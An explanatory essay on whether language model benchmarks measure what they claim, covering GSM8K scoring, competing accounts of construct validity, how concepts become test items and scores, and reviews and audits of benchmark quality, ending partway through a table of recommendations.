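# Whether language model evaluations measure what they claim, and how to revise them with feedback

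## What a benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule that turns the answers into a numerical score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs that read and write text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People also use the scores to draw conclusions about a model, such as that it reasons well or is safe enough to release.

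Benchmark scores matter to both companies and regulators. Companies quote them when they launch a model, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmark results also help determine which general-purpose models are classed as posing a systemic risk, a status that brings extra legal duties.

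### The parts of an evaluation

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 word problems, about 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one training problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. Half of 48 is 24, so the answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

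A test's construct is the property its makers want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives GSM8K's construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can check whether a model wrote "72", but nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so the individual word problems, called items, stand in for it.

The scoring rule is exact match, which gives an answer a point if its final number equals the one in the answer key, regardless of the working. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, a solution can therefore reach the right number by flawed reasoning and still count as correct. The rule can also mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key contains an error. In one of the three sample problems in their paper, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 in total, leaving 14. The printed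 solution adds a stray 3 to the total and arrives at 11, so a model that correctly answered 14 would lose the point. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them. On a 1,000-item test, that could still mean nearly 20 items, which hardly matters when comparing models that score 40% and 60%, but matters a great deal when they score 96% and 97%.

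The score is the share of items the model gets right under particular conditions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to write out its working before answering, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained it to give only the answer, it solved 5.2%. They also gave the model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer the benchmark to handle the arithmetic, so that scores do not differ merely because two laboratories set up the test differently.

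The last element is the claim, which is whatever people conclude from the score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can draw very different claims from the same score. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it reasons like a human expert needs much more evidence than the claim that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and some awareness of one's own thinking.

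A score of 71% on GSM8K can likewise be read as three increasingly broad claims. The first is that the model solved 710 of these 1,000 problems, which needs no argument. The second is a statistical claim that it would solve about 71% of new problems of the same kind. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this quantity "generalized accuracy", and its report AI 800-3 estimates it for 22 models on three benchmarks, using methods related to item response theory (statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together). The third is that the model can reason, which is a claim about the construct and can't be settled by statistics on the 1,000 items alone. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they object to interpretations that extend from "math problems" to "logical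 reasoning".

The history of GSM8K scores gives some reason for the complaint. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model trained in their standard way would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the test. *TinyGSM* (2023) described passing 80% with two small models, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that wrote solutions and a second that chose among them. The training data were artificial problems in the style of GSM8K. The score would look the same whether small models had learned to reason or had learned to do this kind of problem.

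### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whatever it measures. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish the two by quoting the questions "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

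In an invented example, a model scores 71% on a test of 1,000 arithmetic word problems every time it takes the test. The score is reliable. Then someone rewrites the 290 problems the model failed in plainer sentences, keeping the sums the same, and the score rises to 98%. The model could already do nearly all of the sums but had trouble reading the original wording, so the test was partly measuring reading skill.

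The score on run $n$ is $x_n = c + b + e_n$, where $c$ is the score that skill at arithmetic alone would earn (98), $b$ is a constant error from something else that affects the answers (the tangled sentences, −27), and $e_n$ is the luck of that run (0 in this case). Averaging over many runs removes $e_n$, provided that good and bad luck balance out, but leaves $b$ unchanged.

The example is fairly plausible. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the main difficulty of GSM8K to both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, and Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each contributes. A steady score is also fairly easy to get. Cobbe and colleagues set their models to pick the most likely continuation at each step, so repeated runs should give much the same result. This consistency makes the result easier to check, but it isn't evidence of what the items measure.

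An unreliable measure has little validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

### What counts as evidence of validity

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which people argue for using several kinds of evidence together. The main kinds come from psychological and educational testing. Writers disagree about which of them belong under construct validity, but the checks themselves are fairly standard.

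| Kind of validity | What it requires | What one might check for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a plausible test of the construct | Whether a maths teacher would accept the problems as exercises in reasoning |
| Content | The items cover the important parts of the construct | Whether arithmetic word problems leave out too much, such as geometry or proof |
| Convergent | Tests of the same construct agree with one another | Whether models that do well here also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning |
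| Discriminant | Tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same one | Whether the scores merely follow scores on reading tests |
| Criterion | Scores predict an outcome that people care about outside the test | Whether higher-scoring models give pupils better help with homework |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Whether developers neglect other skills in order to raise this number |

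A measure can pass one of these checks and fail others badly. Jacobs and Wallach describe a model that US health providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers used future costs as a proxy for medical need, which is plausible on its face, since sick people tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their costs were lower. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and a comparison with patients' actual health showed that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

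### Why fixed public tests became standard

Machine learning took up benchmarks for more practical reasons. In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to know whether the speech and language projects it funded were making progress. Under what became known as the Common Task Framework, competing teams worked on the same task with the same data, and a referee scored their systems on test items they had not seen. Officials could compare projects without relying on demonstrations, and the teams could see which ideas worked. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarking went from a funding tool to an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous score. Shared tests are also cheap, and developers can run them repeatedly while building a model.

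Over time, benchmarks mostly stopped using a referee. According to statistical theory, test items should be locked away, because people who can repeatedly see their results on the same items will end up fitting their models to them. Researchers put the items on the internet instead. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes that benchmarks "are the mistake that made machine learning", since they worked despite having little theory behind them. More specifically, Salaudeen and colleagues say that when a new training procedure or model design raises scores on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new tasks as well.

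That is decent evidence that benchmarks can pick out better methods, but much weaker evidence that a score measures a general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to the second claim in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title alludes to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. A museum can hold only particular things, in rooms that somebody laid out. Benchmarks, they argue, are likewise finite, specific and tied to a context, yet researchers treat a handful of them as milestones on the way to general intelligence. Their main cases are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that people came to read as a measure of vision, and GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks that people came to read as a measure of language understanding. Both would still cover only particular photographs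 or tasks if more were added.

A test with a limited set of items can still support conclusions beyond those items. A driving test covers a few streets on one morning, but it tells an examiner something about how a person will drive on other streets. The examiner has a fair idea of what driving consists of and can check whether people who pass go on to have fewer accidents. But nobody has defined the full range of tasks that "general reasoning" covers, so it is hard to say whether a benchmark's items are a good sample of it. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to keep to well-defined tasks and to be used alongside other methods, such as audits and error analysis. Salaudeen and colleagues draw a similar but more permissive conclusion, that a test too narrow to support a claim about reasoning may still support a smaller claim.

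### The practice in 2026

Despite this objection, researchers have published more benchmark papers each year. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, searched 1.15 million research papers and found 14,767 that introduce or substantially update a resource for evaluating language models. There were 160 in 2022, 861 in 2023, 2,735 in 2024, 5,277 in 2025 and 5,734 in the first eight months of 2026. These figures count papers rather than separate benchmarks, since several papers can describe versions of one test. A language model sorted the papers. Wang checked a sample of 100 and agreed that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how accurately the model had labelled their designs, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

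About 95% of the 2026 papers use a fixed set of questions, tasks or starting situations, almost unchanged from the same months of 2024. But the share of papers with tests in which the model acts and receives feedback rose from 9.5% to 28.2%. The share that use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, also rose, from 25.8% to 40.3%, while the share in which people grade the answers directly fell from 9.8% to 4.7%.

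NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Keller, Steed and Bergman, writing for the same institute, set out open problems in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. A central one is whether a score means what people say it means. They observe that claims about "mathematical reasoning" often rest only on accuracy at maths problems.

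The other question is whether feedback from the people who use an evaluation can improve it. Keller and colleagues note that researchers and developers usually run evaluations with little involvement from the public or from experts in the field where a model will be used. Those people may notice a wrong answer key, a missing skill or a grading rule that rewards the wrong thing. But each correction changes the test, and after enough of them a higher score might reflect a better model, a better measurement or different questions.

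## Three accounts of what makes a test valid

To tell whether a revised test is better than the old one, we need to know what makes a test valid, and psychologists have never agreed on that. An invented example shows how the three most influential accounts differ. A benchmark has 500 puzzles, and in each one the solver uses a few clues to work out the order of five guests sitting in a row. A model gets 95% of the puzzles right. Does that score show that the model can reason?

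### Cronbach and Meehl: a place in a network

An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but no single outcome can serve as the standard for a test of anxiety or intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed judging such tests by how their scores relate to many other things.

In their view, saying clearly what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network, after the Greek word for law. The laws may connect observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, or constructs to each other. They may be merely statistical, but some must involve observations. A construct is defined by its place in the network, so researchers learn more about anxiety by finding more laws that involve it.

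Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise in perfect step, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but ambitious students might also sweat at failure. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of these two explanations, only anxiety would account for the whole pattern.

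Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity suggests that at least $0.60^2$, or 36%, of the variation does reflect creativity. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

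On this account, the 95% on seating puzzles shows very little by itself. Five guests can sit in only 120 orders, so a short program could try them all, keep the one that fits the clues and score 100%. The same program would fail at every other task people associate with reasoning, such as planning a journey or spotting a bad argument. For the score to count as evidence of reasoning, the model would have to do well on those tasks too, and its results would have to fit the theory's other predictions.

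If a prediction fails, though, the data don't show which part was wrong. Suppose a model solves the puzzles but can't spot a bad argument. The puzzles may not measure reasoning, the theory connecting the two skills may be mistaken, or someone may have run the experiment badly. Researchers may change the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl point out that this redefines the construct, and ask for fresh data to test the new version.

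### Messick and Kane: support for inferences and uses

Samuel Messick, of the US test maker ETS, published a broader account in 1989. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* restates it, defining validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people take on it. Validity therefore belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) also says that validity comes in degrees and can change with new findings.

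An interpretation can go wrong because the test leaves out important parts of the construct or because something irrelevant affects the scores. Tangled wording made the arithmetic test in the earlier example too hard, and a comprehension test is too easy for anyone who already knows the passage. Similarly, a language model's training data may have included the test items or close copies of them (contamination), which can make the test too easy.

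Kane, a later theorist of testing, asks people to set out the whole argument from the test-taker's answers to the final decision, and then to check whether it is complete, coherent and plausible. For the seating puzzles, the argument might be that the model solved 95% of them, so it would solve about 95% of new ones, so it is good at deduction, so it can reason, and so a law firm can trust it to analyse contracts. The first inference needs little more than a fair sample of puzzles, but the last needs evidence of how well the model analyses contracts, which the puzzles can't provide.

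So the score can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. This suits benchmarks, since people draw many different conclusions from them, but "validity" then covers a great deal. Messick includes the social consequences of testing, although he distinguishes harm caused by a flawed test from harm caused by an accurate but unwelcome result, and leaves the latter to social policy. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that validating what a score means and defending its use are different tasks that need different methods. The objection seems right for the puzzles, which could be an excellent measure of reasoning and still be a poor way to choose a model for contract work, where knowledge of the law also matters.

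### Borsboom: a cause of the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the shortest definition. A test is valid if the attribute it is supposed to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has evidence for it, and it does not come in degrees.

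The second condition rules out measures that only correlate with the attribute. Tall people tend to weigh more, so a bathroom scale gives some information about height. But the scale responds to weight, so it would be odd to say it measures height, however strong the correlation. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how an attribute affects test scores rather than its relations to other attributes.

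On this account, the puzzles are valid only if models have some real property of reasoning ability and differences in it produce differences in puzzle scores. Researchers would have to find out how a model arrives at its answers. It might combine the clues and eliminate orders that conflict with them, or it might recognise a puzzle from its training data. Even perfect agreement with other reasoning tests would not show which of these it does. This account is probably closest to what most people mean by "measure", but it is by far the hardest to satisfy.

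### The case for using networks

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science in Munich, thinks the oldest account is the best one for language models at present. The argument of Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, has roughly these premises:

1. People understand "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person, so researchers who use the word need to say what it means and connect their tests to that meaning.
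2. The causal account requires reasoning to exist inside the model, and nobody has shown that it does.
3. The inferential account checks the conclusions people draw from scores but gives little help in saying what reasoning is.
4. A network can say what reasoning is without assuming that it exists as an inner cause.
5. Psychology has a well-tested network from which to start.

Researchers could try to avoid the requirement in premise 1 by defining "reasoning" technically, for example as a score above 90% on seating puzzles. That would not help much if everyone else still read the word in its ordinary sense.

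The natural objection to premise 2 is that interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside models, may supply the missing causal facts. If researchers found a part of the model that carried out reasoning, they could check whether changing it altered the scores. Freiesleben replies that the results so far concern narrow matters, such as how models represent Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, or how they add numbers. This reply depends on current evidence, so new discoveries could overturn it. A stricter response is to stop attributing capabilities to models until somebody finds the causes. Freiesleben rejects this because such attributions help people predict what models will do. A looser response is to treat a capability as just a pattern of behaviour. But success on one task does not cause success on another, so this response gives up the causal claim and is close to the network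 account.

Freiesleben notes that Kane, who defends the inferential account, also thinks claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network, which supports premise 3. But this is more a reason to combine the two accounts, as Salaudeen and colleagues do in their framework, than to choose between them. Freiesleben accepts that they can be complementary, and expects the inferential account to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores.

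Premise 4 faces the most serious difficulty. Borsboom and colleagues argue that networks in psychology hardly ever pick out a single construct. If we know only that reasoning goes with good memory and has little to do with emotional intelligence, many other things will fit the description. Cronbach and Meehl had conceded that the definition becomes "disturbingly loose" when much of the network is missing. Even in research on people, much of it often is. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against a network.

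Freiesleben answers that networks in psychology are thin because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, whereas a language model can take as many as researchers like. This is true, but the number of independent test-takers matters too. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a handful of originals. They also suggest that benchmarks may agree with one another because larger models with more training data do better on all of them. In that case, another hundred benchmarks might not help, because the results would fit both "reasons well" and "had more training".

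For premise 5, Freiesleben turns to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and at the top a general factor that accounts for why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Following this theory, researchers would build separate benchmarks for several reasoning tasks, including syllogisms, planning and continuing number sequences. They would check each benchmark, combine the scores in a weighted average, and see whether the average relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. The seating puzzles would be one part of this, so a high score on them would support a claim about one kind of deduction.

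But the theory describes humans, and the relations it contains need not hold for models. Some studies suggest that models can do very well on reasoning tests and very badly on tests of working memory, which the human theory would not predict. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first and then, if necessary, revise the theory. But the human theory was attractive partly because it kept "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning, and each revision to suit models moves the word further from that meaning. Even so, the network account requires researchers to state in advance what they expect, so that a model can fail to meet it.

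### The objection to human tests

Sühr and colleagues prefer not to start from human tests. They compare using one on a language model to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model doesn't belong to that population, and the construct the test measures may not apply to it.

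Personality tests can easily give misleading scores. Many ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for half of the statements. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for "I am outgoing" and, after reversal, 2 for "I am reserved", which averages 3. Any other constant answer also averages 3. Average human scores in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that ignored the questions could appear to have a typical human personality.

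The technical requirement is measurement invariance, meaning that a test works in the same way for different groups. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for that item and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Invariance requires that test-takers with the same $\xi$ have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A person and a model that reason equally well should therefore be equally likely to solve a given seating puzzle. If the model has seen the puzzle before, they won't be. Researchers can check part of the requirement by estimating the $\lambda_i$ separately from human and model answers and comparing them. In earlier work on personality questionnaires, Sühr and other researchers found that models'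 answers did not vary in the same patterns as people's.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raised an earlier objection, that developers can see what kinds of task an intelligence test contains and write the solution into a program themselves. The test then reflects the developers' intelligence. The program that tries all 120 seating orders is an example.

Sühr and colleagues' argument is less strict than their title. They accept that comparing people and models on the same test can be informative, but they object to inferring a human trait from a model's score. Like Freiesleben, they want theories that make risky predictions, and they say that claims about a trait with a human counterpart, such as intelligence, have to make sense within the networks established for humans. Unlike Freiesleben, they would like researchers to look for new constructs that describe how models differ from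 one another, some of which might have no human equivalent. This avoids borrowing a misleading word, but it doesn't answer the question of whether a model can reason.

### What a ranking can support

Moritz Hardt values benchmarks for something more modest, their ranking of models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which introduces an interview with Hardt, reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Sühr and colleagues summarise part of his explanation as being that models' rankings are often much more stable than their scores. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled pictures, individual models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed the same.

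Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on the seating puzzles, and 68%, 59% and 50% on a new set. The first result doesn't justify saying that the best model "solves 80% of logic puzzles". But that model came first both times, which is reasonable evidence that it is the best of the three at this sort of puzzle. A researcher deciding which of two training methods to keep often needs only this kind of comparison. Sühr and colleagues go further and call specific accuracy figures essentially meaningless. This seems too strong, since a fall from 80% to 68% may show that the new puzzles are harder or that the model had seen some of the old ones.

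Model rankings don't always hold on new test sets. Sühr and colleagues cite some studies in which scores on the original and new test sets were unrelated or inversely related. They also report that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. Hardt's case is therefore strongest for comparing methods under controlled conditions, and weaker for commercial language models, whose developers train them on different data. It doesn't extend to comparisons between models and people.

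The ranking can also depend on how many questions of each kind a test happens to contain. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that improved by 10 percentage points in law and fell by 50 in chemistry would gain about 176 correct answers and lose about 152. Its overall score would rise, and it might overtake another model, though few people would say it had become more intelligent.

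A ranking also can't show that any of the models is good enough. A law firm could use a ranking to decide which model to try first on its contracts, but even the best of five models might make too many mistakes to be usable.

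## Turning a concept into test questions and a score

A law firm that wants a model good enough for its contracts has to say what "good enough" covers before anyone can test for it. Most constructs start out about as vague as this, and somebody has to turn them into items and a scoring rule. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the work into four levels, which they adapt from political science:

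1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word.
2. The explicit definition picks one meaning and says what one would observe if the construct were present.
3. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a scoring rule, a classifier or a set of instructions for human annotators.
4. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

### From a vague idea to a count

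The main example is measuring how much demeaning text about social groups a chatbot produces. The background concept covers every social group and everything anyone might call demeaning, so researchers have to narrow both. They might limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a published definition of demeaning text as text that has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two readers applying that definition could still disagree about whether a sentence is demeaning.

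The definition therefore has to describe what demeaning text looks like. Researchers often identify it by linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or recommending that people treat its members like animals. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives a much longer list, with a sample sentence for each pattern. It also points out that some harms can't appear on such a list. For example, a chatbot's output might make people less able to take part in public debate. That is an effect on people, so researchers would probably have to study how people behave over time to measure it.

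Each pattern then becomes something to count. If pattern $k$ occurs $n_{jk}$ times in output $j$, the total amount of demeaning text is

$$D = \sum_j \sum_k n_{jk}$$

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Employees over 40 are dinosaurs. Put them out to pasture." This scores 2, with one point for equating a group with an animal and one for recommending that people treat the group like one. "Employees over 40 often face discrimination when they look for work" scores 0, because it mentions the group without demeaning it. Adding up the counts is also part of the definition, but it is debatable because it gives comparing people to a disease the same weight as calling them dinosaurs.

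At the third level, people have to count how often the patterns occur. Sociolinguists know how to spot the patterns, members of the three groups know how it feels to be the target of them, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training. Whoever does the counting needs written guidelines that define each pattern, give examples and counterexamples, and explain how context matters. For instance, the guidelines might have to specify whether "dinosaur" counts when a 50-year-old user has asked for jokes about turning 50. Wallach and colleagues also recommend pilot studies to find instructions that annotators interpret in different ways.

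The meaning of the total depends on which outputs the annotators read. A random sample from ordinary use would indicate how much demeaning text a typical user is likely to see. Outputs from conversations in which people try to provoke the chatbot would be more useful to developers who want to prevent such text, but the total would probably be much higher. A chatbot that nobody has used yet is harder to test. Researchers can't simply replay users' messages to an older chatbot, because what users write depends on what the chatbot has just said.

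### Disputes about the definition and disputes about the instrument

Suppose the chatbot also writes, "People with disabilities are so inspirational." None of the patterns above covers this sentence, so it scores 0. But disabled people might well object to it, and Corvi and colleagues class similar praise as demeaning because it reduces people to a single flattering trait. If the researchers add a pattern for such praise, the sentence scores 1.

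Now suppose they have added the missing pattern, but a bug leaves it out of the sum. The sentence scores 0 again, and the total is too low by the same amount as before. This time they need to correct the code, whereas fixing the short list required discussing what is demeaning.

This is the main reason to keep the two kinds of dispute apart. Separating them also lets stakeholders who know nothing about machine learning argue about the definition, which is hard when it exists only in code and annotators' habits. Wallach and colleagues criticise researchers for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping. Both give only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts.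 When two workers disagree, one may have made a mistake, or they may be using different definitions.

Evidence of validity is also hard to interpret without an explicit definition. When a classifier and a group of annotators get different totals, at least one of them is inaccurate if they used the same definition, but both might be accurate if they used different ones. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hate speech, which some people understand as speech that promotes violence and others as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A test could detect one well and the other poorly.

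Two reasonable definitions of a concept can produce quite different labels. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared three definitions of hate-based rhetoric, two written by a language model and one derived from a published paper. They labelled the same texts under each definition and measured how well one set of labels predicted another. Their score is $1 - CE/H$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the other set and $CE$ is the prediction error remaining after seeing it. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the other labels don't help. Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric, and from 0.12 to 0.32 for "digital empathy". Careless labelling would also lower these scores, so not all of the gap below 1 is due to the definitions.

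The same work suggests why people skip this step. An expert in hateful content gave all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric 1 out of 5 for clarity. The language model wrote some circular definitions, such as one that explained race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. Each of the two experts spent about 15 hours just checking the definitions of one construct. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't test whether a better definition leads to better labels, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. In practice, the definition and the instrument aren't fully separate either, as Wallach and colleagues accept that researchers will revise a definition when it takes too many resources to apply.

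### How benchmarks fare

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives some idea of how often researchers carry out these steps. It began with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The review therefore omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review and the roughly 11,000 evaluation papers Wang counted for 2025 and the first eight months of 2026.

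Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, so their agreement can be used to check reliability. Bean and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.524 over 30 questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no question, the score is $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agreed.

Although that average is moderate, some of the questions that matter most here scored very low. The reviewers agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its construct, for a score of 0.07. The scores were 0.12 for how a paper chose its items, 0.15 for how realistic its tasks were, 0.31 for whether it assessed validity and 0.32 for whether the definition was contested. The percentages that follow are therefore rough.

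**Definition.** The reviewers found a definition of the construct in 78.2% of papers. But they agreed with each other less often than two people answering "yes" at random 78% of the time, who would agree on about 66% of papers. With so few papers, the shortfall could be chance, but the reviewers probably also differed over what counts as a definition. Several of the same researchers later wrote in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition. According to the review, 47.8% of the definitions given are contested, as with "harmlessness". The counts in its appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, suggest closer to 53%.

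Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer a question. About 41% include artificial tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and saying what each speaker believes. Some benchmarks draw on readily available data, with 12.3% taking all their items from it and another 27.0% taking only part. (Elsewhere the review gives 27.0% as the total.) Most benchmarks, 81.3%, use exact match for at least some of their scoring.

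Only 16.0% of evaluations use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, even though a basic estimate takes one line to calculate. For a score of 71% on 1,000 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points, so another model's score of 73% could well be higher by chance.

**Evidence of validity.** Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measures its construct, but the standard for evidence was low. Even the authors' suggestion that their design better captured users' intentions could count. The reviewers also credited 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting, but most of these were benchmarks they already considered realistic. Only 23 compared their results with those from a more realistic setting.

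Benchmark developers seldom seem to claim more than their definitions allow. The reviewers judged that 435 benchmarks made claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions and 18 did not, and they agreed on this question 93% of the time. The problems are more often in the definition and the evidence, or in the broader conclusions that other people draw from the scores.

### Two ways to miss the construct

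Messick thought that missing parts and irrelevant demands both affect every test to some extent.

A benchmark built from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues point out that such a benchmark wouldn't predict how well a model copes with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Running more models on the same problems would never reveal this gap, since none of the problems contain awkward numbers, so someone has to notice it and write new problems.

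But whether this is a gap depends on the construct. Convenient numbers help if the benchmark is supposed to measure mathematical insight, because they keep arithmetic from getting in the way, but they leave out an important part of the task if it is supposed to show whether a model can solve quantitative problems at work.

A strict output format is a common demand that can be irrelevant to the construct being tested. About 21% of the reviewed benchmarks require structured answers, for example in JSON, a data format that programs can read. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), models that solved 77–85% of GSM8K problems scored 0% when an answer also had to be valid JSON and the prompt gave no guidance on the format, although their arithmetic was the same. The format is relevant when a test measures whether a model can pass its answers to other software. Messick makes a similar point about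 testing people. Skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wanted to assess.

Some irrelevant demands are much harder to spot. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in public software, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested features.

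Including those with other faults, 59.4% of the audited tasks were flawed. OpenAI chose tasks that its model tended to fail, so this isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of it. They had passed an earlier check in which three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, whereas at least six reviewed each task in the audit.

### What a checklist can do

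Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They don't estimate the costs, so the last column below is only a rough judgment.

| Recommendation | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Say precisely what it covers and leaves out, and measure its parts separately | Low for a sentence, high for a definition that annotators can apply |
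| Measure only the construct | Test irrelevant demands, such as formatting, on their own | Moderate |
| Choose representative items | Sample deliberately or at random, and check the items | High |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report what came from older tests and what changed | Low |
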